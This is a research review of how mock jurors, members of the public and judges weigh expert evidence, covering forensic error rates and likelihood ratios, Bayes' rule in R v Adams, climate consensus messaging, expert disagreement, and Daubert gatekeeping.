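Mentioning error rates made people more cautious about fingerprint evidence. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 people a written trial about a shop robbery in which one piece of evidence, either a fingerprint or a voice comparison, linked the defendant to the crime. The expert either declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions mentioned error rates in some versions. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with the fingerprint than with the voice comparison.

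Hearing about error rates reduced guilty votes when the expert had declared a fingerprint match, but not when he had given a likelihood ratio or when the evidence was a voice comparison. Garrett and colleagues suggest that error rates matter most for evidence people already assume to be very reliable. Jurors who already doubt voice comparison learn less from hearing that it can go wrong. But a study would have to compare examiners with good and bad records to show whether error rates help jurors tell reliable examiners from unreliable ones.

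Ribeiro and colleagues compared examiners' test records with likelihood ratios. In their first experiment, 738 people, nearly all living in England, read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Half learned how examiners had done on 200 test pairs of prints, with accuracy ranging from 50 to 99 percent. The other half were given a likelihood ratio between 5 and 550,000. Participants then estimated the chance that the defendant had left the print. Their estimates depended more on the strength of the evidence when they saw examiners' records than when they saw a likelihood ratio.

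The comparison was slightly uneven because the examiners' accuracy records and the likelihood ratios covered different ranges. An examiner who is right half the time provides a likelihood ratio of 1, and one who is right 99 percent of the time provides a ratio of 99. Participants who started at even odds should therefore have ended anywhere from 50 to 99 percent depending on the record, but only from 83 to almost 100 percent depending on the likelihood ratio. This gave them more room to show that they understood the records. For participants who started with very low odds, the likelihood ratios should have made the larger difference.

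In a second experiment with 499 people, those who received both the record and the likelihood ratio tended to rely on the record and discount the ratio. Ribeiro and colleagues had not predicted this, but it can be the right response. In the worked example, the strength of the match as evidence depends almost completely on the laboratory's error rate.

Records from real examiners can be informative. In a 2011 test that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, fingerprint examiners correctly declared a match for 409 of 444 pairs from the same finger, and wrongly declared one for 3 of 444 pairs from different fingers. A match from these examiners has a likelihood ratio of about 136. But jurors may not hear such figures. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, which examined expert reports and testimony in an Australian case, found that experts tended to omit or say little about their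 ability and consistency.

### Numbers or words

Forensic scientists can express the strength of the same match in several ways. An expert may say that one person in 100 would match, that the findings are 100 times more likely if the defendant is the source than if someone else is, or that the findings give "moderate support" to the conclusion that the defendant is the source. Official scales assign each phrase a range of likelihood ratios.

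Each format seems to lead to a different mistake. Thompson and Newman asked participants whether either of two statements correctly interpreted the expert's testimony. Both statements wrongly converted the expert's figure into the chance that the defendant was the source, an error closely related to the prosecutor's fallacy. In a separate 2014 experiment, which Morrison and colleagues review, some participants took the expert's weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence.

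| How the expert expressed the match | Accepted at least one fallacious statement | Took weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Random match probability | 78% | Not tested |
| Likelihood ratio | 86% | 13% |
| Words | 26% | 64% |

Verbal phrases worked poorly in the 2014 experiment because many participants took "weak or limited support" as a reason to doubt the prosecution's case. When they also saw the full scale of phrases and corresponding numbers, the share making this mistake fell to 32 percent. The inference can be reasonable, since a juror may expect a prosecutor with a strong case to offer stronger evidence. But the expert was describing only the forensic evidence, which favoured guilt.

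The high percentages for the fallacy may overstate how many people would commit it unprompted. One of the false statements was that the DNA was "one million times more likely" to have come from the defendant than from a random person. This wording closely resembles a correct likelihood ratio, and 91 percent of participants who had heard a likelihood ratio accepted it, compared with 18 percent of those who had heard the evidence described in words. Participants may have recognised the phrasing without noticing that the meaning had changed. They still rated their understanding of the evidence at 6 out of 7 on average.

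When researchers instead ask people for their own probabilities, they find the fallacy much less often. Only 0.3 percent of Nance and Morris's jurors gave exactly the probability of guilt that the fallacy implies, though this count misses anyone who committed the fallacy and then rounded the result. The wording of the testimony also matters. In early experiments that Kaye and colleagues summarise, 22 percent of participants committed the fallacy after hearing that there was a 2 percent chance that the defendant's hair would match if he were innocent. Only 5 percent did so after hearing that 2 percent of people had such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

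In Thompson and Newman's experiment, participants who heard random match probabilities also convicted more often when the match was stronger. Among those who heard likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions, conviction rates did not differ reliably between strong and moderate evidence. On the stepped scale, however, the format did not significantly affect how far people moved.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the existing research can't show which format people understand best. In nearly all the studies they reviewed, people gave stronger evidence more weight, but they may have only been sorting likelihood ratios into small and large, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, for instance, estimates were about the same for ratios of 5 and 55, and about the same for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Jurors who judge this way would give a good match and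 an excellent one about the same weight.

Morrison and colleagues still recommend likelihood ratios, for reasons mostly unrelated to jurors. A random match probability works only when samples from the same source always look the same, as clear DNA profiles do. Two recordings of one person's voice always differ somewhat, so an expert must also consider how probable those differences are if the speaker is the same.

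### Explaining Bayes' rule to a jury

An English court tried to teach jurors the full calculation in *R v Adams*, a rape case from the 1990s. The prosecution's DNA evidence had a random match probability of 1 in 200 million, which the defence argued could be 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million. Other evidence favoured the defendant, Denis Adams. The victim had not picked him out at an identity parade and had given a description that did not fit him, and a former girlfriend had provided an alibi.

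The defence had the jury taught Bayes' rule using illustrative numbers. The odds started at 200,000 to 1 against Adams's guilt. The victim's evidence was nine times as probable if he was innocent as if he was guilty, and the alibi was twice as probable. Aitken and Taroni give these figures, and the remaining figures follow by multiplication.

| Random match probability | Odds on guilt after all the evidence | Probability |
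|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

The calculation shows that the dispute over the match probability mattered a great deal. Jurors might not have guessed this, since even the lowest figure was in the millions. The jury convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, saying that jurors should use common sense rather than a formula. A second jury heard about Bayes' rule and also convicted him. The court dismissed his second appeal, calling such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment".

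A recent experiment gives the court some support. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people a video of an expert who compared voice recordings and reported a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. For some participants, the expert also explained what a likelihood ratio means and how to use it to update their odds.

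When someone starts at even odds and hears a likelihood ratio of 30, Bayes' rule and the prosecutor's fallacy both lead to final odds of 30 to 1, so the answer doesn't show which one they followed. Leaving aside these answers, 7 of 232 participants who heard the explanation updated their odds exactly as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear it. The fallacy was almost as common with the explanation (13 percent) as without it (17 percent).

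A better explanation might help more. The expert illustrated the method with a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of the ratio in the case, and his first example began at even odds, where the fallacy happens to give the right answer. Thompson and colleagues also found that participants who had a higher opinion of the expert's testimony gave his figure more weight. Those who discounted the figure may have understood it but doubted the expert or his method.

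## Experiments and surveys on expert consensus and disagreement

Few people could do the calculation that the defence put to the Adams jury, and most scientific questions don't come with such clear numbers. Grundmann and Cheng propose that non-experts rely instead on what most experts believe. This helps only if people know how far experts agree and change their minds when they find out. Researchers have mostly tested this on climate change, because almost all climate scientists agree that humans are causing it and the public underestimates that agreement.

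### Telling people about a consensus

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people recruited online. Participants first estimated what share of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Their average answer was 85 percent, about 12 points too low. A third of them then read that the true figure is 97 percent. Another third read both this and that 88 percent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. The rest read an unrelated message. Everyone then estimated the consensus again and gave their own views.

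The table compares people who read only the 97 percent message with people who read the unrelated one. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column gives d in a more familiar form, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Effect of the message (d) | Share of the comparison group below the average reader of the message |
|---|---|---|
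| Estimate of the consensus | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message corrected people's estimates of the consensus but hardly changed their own beliefs, and there was slight evidence against any effect on support for action. Adding the 88 percent figure did not increase worry, support for action or belief in a crisis.

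A small change in belief may have been reasonable, because someone who already thinks 85 percent of scientists agree doesn't learn much from hearing that 97 percent do. Participants who started with lower estimates did become more convinced that climate change is happening, but there was no clear sign that they changed more on the other questions. The sample may also understate the effect on the general public, because 68 percent of participants had a university degree and better-educated people tend to know more about the consensus already.

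Two findings in the preprint *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* suggest that participants were not just repeating the number they had read. Consensus messages still improve estimates even if every answer at or near 97 percent is attributed to memory or a wish to please the researcher. People who answered exactly 97 percent also changed their own beliefs slightly more than others did, whereas mere repetition should not have changed those beliefs. The improvement fades, however. In a survey of 6,301 Americans, 40 percent of the original effect remained after 26 days, according to Altiorem's *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*.

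### The dispute over what these messages achieve

Supporters of consensus messages often rely on the gateway belief model, in which a more accurate estimate of the consensus changes people's beliefs and worries, and those changes increase their support for action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found effects at every step, including on support for action.

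This conflicts less with the 27-country result than it seems to, because the effect shrinks at each step of the model. Suppose a message raises estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of that estimate raises belief by 0.3, and each standard deviation of belief raises support by 0.3, then support rises by 0.47 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.04 standard deviations. The 27-country experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. But the evidence for the model's later steps is weaker than for its first, because researchers randomly assign who reads the message but not who believes it. People who accept the 97 percent figure may differ in other ways from people who don't.

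Hearing about a consensus among climate scientists may also change what people think of the scientists. In a survey experiment with 2,545 people, *Learning from and about scientists* found that the consensus message made climate scientists seem more credible, and especially more skilled. This increase in credibility accounted for up to about 40 percent of the message's effect on belief. Inferring credibility from consensus is reasonable if the scientists reached their opinions independently, since experts who are usually right will usually agree.

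The legal scholar Dan Kahan has long doubted that a number can settle such questions, because people's values affect whom they count as an expert. In 2011 he and two colleagues showed Americans a fictional scientist with a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. One version of the scientist called climate change an established danger, and the other thought the evidence was unsettled. People with egalitarian values were much more likely to accept him as an expert in the first version, while people with individualistic values were more likely to in the second. The researchers found similar divisions over nuclear waste and the carrying of concealed handguns.

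It can be sensible to think less of an expert who denies something you have good reason to believe. But if people accept someone as an expert only when that person agrees with them, each side will believe that most experts support it, and no expert will be able to correct either side. A consensus message partly avoids this problem by telling people what share of scientists agree, though they can still dismiss the scientists who were counted.

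Values seem to weaken the effect of messages about the scientific consensus on climate change without reversing it. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. They thought conservatives might resent being pressed to agree, but found no evidence that the messages backfired. In the 27-country experiment, right-leaning participants and those who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others, because their initial estimates were further off. Among people with the same starting estimate, however, those on the left changed theirs more.

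Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that, in a separate study of 63 countries, the message raised support for climate policy by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. The Canadian result may be a sign that the message can backfire in some places, but these are two results picked from 63, and chance alone would make some countries look very different from others. The 27-country experiment found no sign that the effect on support varied between countries.

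Kahan also questions whether effects from laboratory studies last in ordinary life, where people hear opposing messages and have loyalties to defend. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested the message door to door in the United States and, as its title indicates, found a change in belief. But only 158 people took part, too few to measure the effect with any precision if the true effect is as small as in the 27-country experiment.

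In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the parties, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The most successful message combined the consensus with a warning about fake debates, according to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*. According to a summary of the megastudy, that message raised belief by about 3 points and lowered donations by about 4.

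In all these experiments the consensus was real and overwhelming. The results show that people move a little towards the experts' view, but they can't show whether people would respond differently to a consensus that was weak or not genuine, because no group heard about one.

### Hearing one expert from each side

Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, compared strong and weak consensus in two experiments, which he describes in *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016). In one, participants saw how a panel of economists had answered several questions. On whether a carbon tax would be an efficient way to reduce emissions, 93 agreed, 5 were uncertain and 2 disagreed. On whether a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38 agreed, 27 were uncertain and 36 disagreed.

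Some participants saw only these counts. Others also read a short comment from one economist on each side. All participants then rated how far the economists agreed on each question. Those who had read the comments saw less difference between the levels of agreement on the carbon tax and the minimum wage, even though they had seen the same counts. They also distinguished less between the two kinds of question when judging whether economists agreed enough to guide policy. Derek Koehler found similar results in the other experiment, which used critics' opinions of films.

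The comments should not have affected the ratings of agreement, because an editor can find one economist for each side whether the panel splits 93 to 2 or 38 to 36. The judgments about policy are harder to fault, because a reader who found the dissenting economist's argument convincing might reasonably want more agreement before the government acts.

Derek Koehler suggests that readers may picture the dispute as one person against another, and that this affects their impression of the whole field. They may also struggle to discount a plausible argument after learning that hardly any experts accept it, or the conflict may leave them unsure. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

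News organisations such as the BBC have tried to avoid false balance by reporting what most experts think as well as the opposing views. Derek Koehler's results suggest this helps less than they hope. Juries and judges of debates between AI systems are usually worse off, because they hear one advocate for each side and are not told how many experts hold each view.

### Agreement that comes from a single source

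A count can also mislead if many of the people counted are repeating the same source. In one analysis, more than 80 percent of climate-denying blogs relied on a single person for their claims about polar bears, and that person had done no relevant research. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) cited this case in *The Illusion of Consensus* and tested whether readers notice when people are repeating one source.

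In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting that it would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting that it would not. A second group read the same five articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article from each side. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

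The second group was almost as confident as the first, although it would have been less confident if its readers had taken independence into account. Both groups were far more confident than the third. Yousif and colleagues repeated the design with several changes, using 240 new participants each time. The table shows how much more confident participants were than people who read one article from each side.

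| Experiment | Four separate sources | One source repeated four times |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| Japan's economy, after recalling the sources | 14 points | 11 points |
| Japan's economy, only people who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| News about a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

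Inattention doesn't explain these results, because participants identified the sources they had read about at rates well above chance. Nor does a belief that repeating one source is as good as using separate sources. Before the fourth experiment, half the participants said that articles with separate sources would be more believable, and 16 percent said the reverse. Even those who preferred separate sources did not reliably act on that preference.

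But the experiments don't show that people ignore dependence completely. Confidence was higher with separate sources every time. With 80 people in each group, the first experiment could have missed a real difference of about 7 points. When participants had to recall the sources before giving their opinion, Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme answers and found signs of partial discounting. A second run of that experiment gave the same result.

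The bear example shows that people can discount repetition almost entirely. If four reports that a bear was on the school grounds all come from one student, only one person saw it. Repetition of an economic forecast is harder to interpret, because readers may assume that four journalists chose the same expert because she is the best one. Their choice would then be evidence of her reliability, much as a careful follower's endorsement can be. Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students to make this assumption less likely, though they admit that readers could still have thought the students had picked the most persuasive source.

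The separate sources may also have been less independent than they seemed. Four economists may all be relying on the same government statistics, whereas four students who see a bear have each made their own observation. In 2022 Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes tested a similar explanation in four experiments. People failed to distinguish separate sources from repeated ones when it was unclear whether the separate sources had used separate data. They did so more consistently when the researchers stressed that the data were separate.

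This suggests that the original result reflects difficulty in working out which sources rely on others, more than a failure to notice repetition. Participants in these experiments had little difficulty because every article named its source. Readers of ordinary news and jurors told that a method is generally accepted often don't know where the agreement came from.

### Why people think experts disagree

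How people interpret open disagreement among experts depends partly on why they think the experts disagree. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, surveyed 342 Americans about 56 forecasts, ranging from the unemployment rate in six months to the number of bison on the western prairies in 50 years. Each participant rated seven of the forecasts on how often experts disagree about such things, how complex and random the subject is, and the experts' knowledge, competence, bias and willingness to admit uncertainty.

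Dieckmann and colleagues averaged the ratings for each forecast and looked for the ratings that best predicted how much disagreement people perceived. They did not ask people to explain the disagreements. They ran the analysis separately for people who scored high and low on tests of reasoning and numeracy, and for people who thought they knew more about the subject and those who thought they knew less. Better-educated participants did better on the tests.

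| Participants | They perceived more disagreement where they thought that... | Variation between forecasts explained |
|---|---|---|
| High test scores | the subject was complex and random, and experts were biased | 46% |
| Low test scores | experts were less competent | 11% |
| More self-rated knowledge | experts were biased | 25% |
| Less self-rated knowledge | experts were less competent | 20% |

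People who thought they knew a subject well did not score better on the tests, and they associated disagreement with bias rather than with the difficulty of forecasting. Difficulty surely explains much of the disagreement over many of these forecasts. No one, however competent or honest, has the information to predict crime rates 50 years from now.

The survey can't show whether people conclude from disputes that experts are incompetent or expect more disputes in fields whose experts they already think poorly of. In an older Finnish study of disputes over food additives, less educated people blamed the difficulty of obtaining knowledge and more educated people blamed self-interest, nearly the opposite of the survey's pattern. That study used interviews about a single topic, so the findings may differ because of the method, the country or the subject.

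Each explanation for why experts disagree gives a listener a different reason to trust or distrust them. Suppose two economists predict unemployment rates of 4 and 8 percent. A listener who blames incompetence has reason to trust economists less in general, including the one who turns out to be right. This general scepticism resembles the reaction of mock jurors to an opposing expert. A listener who blames bias can better judge which economist to trust if she knows that one of them works for the government whose record is in question. If she suspects both equally, she is no better able to choose between them than the first listener. Someone who blames the complexity of the economy can still think both economists are competent and honest, but should put less confidence in either prediction.

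Researchers know less about whether people's trust changes in these ways. In 2015 Dieckmann and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically studied how such explanations affect which side people believe. Later work suggests that trust also affects how people explain disputes. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, describe an earlier survey in which people who mistrusted scientists rated every proposed reason for disputes as more likely, even reasons that didn't blame the scientists. In their own surveys, the reasons people gave depended more on attitudes and worldviews than on knowledge or skill. Teaching people that honest experts can disagree may therefore do little to increase trust among those who already distrust experts.

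People take into account who the experts are. In German studies that Dieckmann and Johnson review, participants were more likely to blame the researchers' motives for a disagreement when one researcher worked in industry and the other at a university. This is sensible, given how rarely company-funded studies of cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions.

In *How people decide who is correct when groups of scientists disagree* (2024), Johnson, Mayorga and Dieckmann gave 3,150 Americans information about the opposing scientists in real disputes over dark matter, sea level rise and marijuana. The most influential cues were which side had the majority, whose findings other researchers had replicated, the quality of each side's information and the scientists' experience. These cues mattered most for dark matter and least for marijuana. They had less effect on people who mistrusted scientists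 in general, but participants' knowledge of science and existing views on the topic made almost no difference.

These are mostly good cues, and replication is especially useful because a repeated study, unlike a repeated opinion, can provide new data. Participants used it here, although Wiechert and colleagues found that laypeople had no more confidence in a replication than in a single original study. People may see the value of replication more easily when comparing two sides than when judging one study alone.

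## Surveys, tests and court records of judges as gatekeepers

Jurors hear an expert only if the judge allows the testimony, so a good gatekeeper could protect them from research whose flaws they would miss. But only 7.35 percent of federal judges have an undergraduate degree in science or technology, according to a finding cited in *How Experts View* (2025). After deciding *Daubert*, the Supreme Court sent the case back to an appeals court, whose judges called themselves "certainly no match for any of the witnesses whose testimony we are reviewing" (quoted in Faigman, *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, 2025).

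### What judges understand of the *Daubert* factors

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges, partly through structured telephone interviews. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, including those whose states had not adopted *Daubert*. Moreno's *Eyes Wide Shut* reports that 94 percent said *Daubert* had some or a great deal of value for their own decisions.

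Judges had more difficulty with the underlying science. Gatowski and colleagues asked them how they would apply each factor and assessed whether their answers showed a clear understanding of it. By this standard, 5 percent understood falsifiability and 4 percent understood error rate.

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The claim that a lethal dose of arsenic always reaches every organ is falsifiable, because one poisoned body with arsenic in only two organs would refute it. The claim that arsenic sometimes stays in a few organs, for reasons that differ from person to person, is much harder to test.

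Error rates are confusing because a method can miss a true match or declare a false one. In the 2011 fingerprint test, examiners did not give the correct answer in 4.3 percent of all comparisons, mostly because they failed to declare true matches. But a judge deciding how far to trust a reported match needs the rate of false matches, which was 0.7 percent.

The survey measured what judges could explain, which may differ from how well they decide. The judges who did not show a clear understanding probably included some with a vague grasp of the idea and some with none. In a real case, a judge also has written arguments from both sides, and may follow a dispute about an error rate without being able to define the term in an interview. Still, some judges probably overestimated their knowledge. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* (Jurs, 2015) reports that the judges were divided over whether they had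 the background to handle scientific evidence, so far more than 5 percent must have thought they did.

Judges seem more comfortable with factors that let them rely on other scientists. In the survey by Gatowski and colleagues, 93 percent of judges called general acceptance useful and 92 percent called peer review useful. Jurs later surveyed judges in six states, three of which used *Frye* and three a test like *Daubert*'s. Of the 158 who answered every question, 96 percent found general acceptance helpful and 70 percent found error rates helpful, the lowest figure for any *Daubert* factor. The 158 were 16 percent of the judges he had invited, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

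Relying on other scientists may be sensible for a judge who cannot assess a method, but *Daubert* requires judges to examine the method independently.

### Whether judges notice a flawed study

Judges who can't define a scientific term might still recognise bad research. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested this in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000). Judges read about an expert's psychological research, which was either sound or had one of three flaws: a missing control group, a confound or possible experimenter bias. The descriptions also varied in whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the research.

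Only 17 percent of the judges said they would admit the testimony. Neither the quality of the research nor its publication affected their decisions, so their strictness reflected general scepticism. Suppose these judges screened 100 experts, half of whom had done sound research. They would admit about 17, and about half of those would have done flawed research. The jury would hear fewer bad experts, but the experts it heard would be no more reliable on average than if every expert had testified.

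The judges were more willing to admit the testimony when they thought the study was valid, but their impressions of its validity were a poor guide to whether it was actually flawed. Their decisions were also related to how well they thought jurors could evaluate science, and how well they thought cross-examination and opposing experts could expose flaws. Mock-jury experiments give judges little reason to count on any of these safeguards.

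The result for peer review is surprising, given how many judges call it useful. They may think it should matter but give it little weight in a particular case, or they may cite it mainly to support a decision reached on other grounds.

Judges with scientific training distinguished better than untrained judges between the sound study and the one with a confound, rating the first higher and the second lower. This is encouraging because mock jurors had trouble with confounds. Training made no difference to how judges rated studies with a missing control group or possible experimenter bias. The trained judges may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to their training.

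The effect of training on how judges evaluate forensic evidence is less clear. In *Judges and Forensic Science Education*, Garrett, Gardner and colleagues (2021) surveyed 164 judges from 39 states who had attended programmes at the National Judicial College. About 30 percent reported more than a week of training in forensic science. Judges with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and said they excluded more evidence, but they did not rate the reliability of forensic methods differently. They may have learned to spot weak testimony within each discipline or just become stricter. The survey can't show which, because the judges did not evaluate any testimony.

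The judges' general beliefs about forensic science were fairly accurate. They considered DNA evidence the most reliable and bite marks and shoeprints the least reliable. They underestimated the error rates of most methods, but by much less than laypeople, lawyers and some forensic practitioners do.

Faigman doubts that judges will ever learn enough science, because many of them went to law school to avoid it. In 2023 people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics made up only 6.6 percent of American law school applicants. He proposes that independent scientists review experts' reports for the court, much as they review articles for journals. A company he co-founded sold such reviews until 2020. Many lawyers preferred reviews that supported their side, and several judges told him they did not want to hire a business.

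### What changed after *Daubert*

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges in 1991, two years before *Daubert*, and again in 1998. Each judge described their most recent civil trial with expert testimony. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports that judges limited or excluded some of that testimony in 25 percent of the trials in the first survey and 41 percent in the second. The share of judges who held pretrial hearings on whether to admit experts rose from 51 to 77 percent. Yet among judges already serving before *Daubert*, 60 percent did not think their procedures had changed much.

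The real increase in exclusions may have been larger. The surveys covered only trials in which at least one expert testified, so they missed cases in which the judge excluded every expert. A plaintiff who needs expert testimony to prove what caused an injury will often lose without a trial if the judge excludes their only expert.

Judges mostly excluded testimony for reasons that had little to do with scientific method. Of the judges who limited or excluded testimony in 1998, 47 percent said it was irrelevant, 42 percent that the witness was unqualified, and 40 percent that it would not help the jury or judge decide the case. Only 18 percent said the expert's principles or methods were unreliable. The table compares how often these judges cited each *Daubert* factor with how many of the state judges in Jurs's survey called it helpful.

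| Factor | State judges who found it helpful | Federal judges who cited it when excluding testimony |
|---|---|---|
| General acceptance | 96% | Under 8% |
| Testing | 91% | Under 8% |
| Peer review | 88% | Under 8% |
| Known or potential error rate | 70% | Under 2% |

The two groups answered different questions more than a decade apart, so the gap does not mean that judges misreported what they do. Many experts do not present research that the factors would easily apply to. Doctors and mental health specialists made up over 40 percent of the experts in the 1998 survey, and economists another 12 percent. Chemists, toxicologists, metallurgists and other scientific specialists made up less than 8 percent.

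Judges also depend on lawyers to point out problems with expert testimony. Nobody disputed its admissibility in 46 percent of the 1998 trials, and judges raised the question on their own in only 3 percent. Fifty-four percent of lawyers report filing more pretrial motions to exclude experts since *Daubert*. But lawyers in experiments often missed flaws in research, and if neither the lawyer nor the judge notices a flaw, a stricter rule won't keep the study out.

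Judges and lawyers agreed that the most common problem with experts was that they abandoned objectivity and argued for the side that had hired them. This had also been the most common problem in 1991. Judges ranked conflicts between experts that defied "reasoned assessment" fourth of 12 problems in 1998, and lawyers ranked them third.

### What published opinions leave out

Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, of the RAND Institute for Civil Justice, studied published rulings from federal trial courts. According to Jurs, the chance that an expert's reliability was at issue rose from 68–71 percent in the four years before *Daubert* to 76–89 percent in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find the expert unreliable. Dixon and Gill concluded that judges had tightened their standards, which encouraged lawyers to bring more challenges. Moreno reports that they said whether closer screening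 produced better outcomes "has not been determined".

Such disputes are much rarer in ordinary cases than these figures suggest. In Jurs's survey, about two thirds of judges said lawyers challenged an expert's reliability in no more than 5 percent of cases with experts. Judges seldom write an opinion about an expert whom nobody has challenged, and they decide many routine challenges without publishing their reasons, so published opinions cover an unusual set of disputes. Opinions would also have discussed reliability more after *Daubert* if judges had reached the same decisions but explained them more fully.

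Even a complete record of rulings could mislead, because lawyers change which experts they offer when they expect stricter judges. Suppose lawyers offer 100 experts, 20 of them unsound, and judges exclude ten of the unsound ones. Judges then get better at recognising unsound experts, so lawyers stop offering 12 of the 20, and judges exclude the other eight. The record would show fewer exclusions even though the judges had improved.

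| | Experts offered | Experts excluded | Exclusion rate | Unsound experts who testify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| After | 88 | 8 | 9% | 0 |

Neither Dixon and Gill's figures nor those of the Federal Judicial Center can show whether judges got better at telling sound experts from unsound ones, because nobody knows which of the excluded experts were unsound. The exclusion rate could fall slightly even if gatekeeping had become perfect, and it could rise because judges had started excluding sound experts.

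Edward Cheng, who later proposed the consensus rule, and Albert Yoon avoided some of these problems in a 2005 study of where defendants chose to fight their cases. A defendant sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If *Daubert* keeps out more plaintiffs' experts than *Frye*, defendants should move cases more often from states that use *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon compared New York, which had kept *Frye*, with Connecticut, which adopted *Daubert*'s approach in 1997, and then looked at a larger group of states. They found no evidence that a state's choice of rule made a difference.

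One explanation is that *Daubert* made judges more alert to weak science, whichever rule they officially followed. The survey by Gatowski and colleagues supports this, since most judges in *Frye* states also found *Daubert* valuable. Judges may also reach similar decisions because they rely on general acceptance under both rules. But Cheng and Yoon measured how defendants behaved, not how judges ruled. Defendants have other reasons to prefer a federal court, such as a different pool of jurors, and these could hide a modest effect of the rule.

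### Whether judges assess error under other names

A judge who points out that a study had no control group is explaining why its conclusion might be wrong, even if she never mentions an error rate. Meixner and Seidman Diamond (2014) argue in *The Hidden Daubert Factor* that earlier research missed this kind of reasoning. They counted the words that judges devoted to each *Daubert* factor in 208 federal trial court cases, and treated any direct assessment of a method's validity as a discussion of its potential error rate.

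By this count, judges discussed potential error more often and at greater length than any other factor. These discussions also predicted whether the judge admitted the evidence. Meixner and Seidman Diamond conclude that judges often make a real effort to assess an expert's method instead of relying on peer review and general acceptance as shortcuts.

Their argument helps explain why so few federal judges cited error rates in the 1998 survey. The survey listed a high or unknown error rate and unreliable principles and methods as separate reasons, and judges cited the second about nine times as often. A judge who worried that a method produced wrong answers could have ticked only the second.

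Judges write more about error than about peer review, but this does not show that they assess methods well. A judge could write several pages about a method and still misjudge it. The judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment considered validity, but their decisions did not depend on whether the study was sound. Meixner and Seidman Diamond's definition of error also covers almost anything a judge might say about whether a method works, while peer review is a single and often simple question. Judges would probably write more about error even if they cared equally about both.

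The link with rulings is also hard to interpret because judges write opinions to justify their decisions. A judge who excludes an expert mainly for seeming biased may still describe every weakness in the expert's method. Researchers would learn more by studying methods whose error rates later became known and checking whether judges had been more willing to admit the accurate ones.

### Plaintiffs' experts and prosecutors' experts

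The same federal rule covers expert testimony in civil and criminal cases, but judges seem to apply it differently. In 2000 the legal scholar D. Michael Risinger reviewed published opinions and found that defendants in civil cases usually won their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while defendants in criminal cases almost always lost their challenges to the prosecution's. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues also studied opinions in criminal cases. According to Jurs, trial judges had admitted more than 74 percent of the experts, but the rate differed greatly between prosecution and defence experts.

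Selection of which rulings get appealed could produce much of the difference within criminal cases. Suppose trial judges admit 80 percent of experts from each side. American prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal, so most appeals come from convicted defendants, who object that the judge let a prosecution expert testify or kept a defence expert out. Someone who read only the appeals might find that judges had admitted nearly all the prosecution's experts and hardly any of the defence's, even though they had admitted both sides' experts at the same rate.

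Defendants who challenge the other side's expert before trial do much better in civil cases than in criminal ones. One reason may be that companies facing large claims can pay for specialists to find flaws in a plaintiff's evidence, while many criminal defendants rely on a public defender with little money for experts. Judges may also be reluctant to exclude a kind of evidence that courts have accepted for decades.

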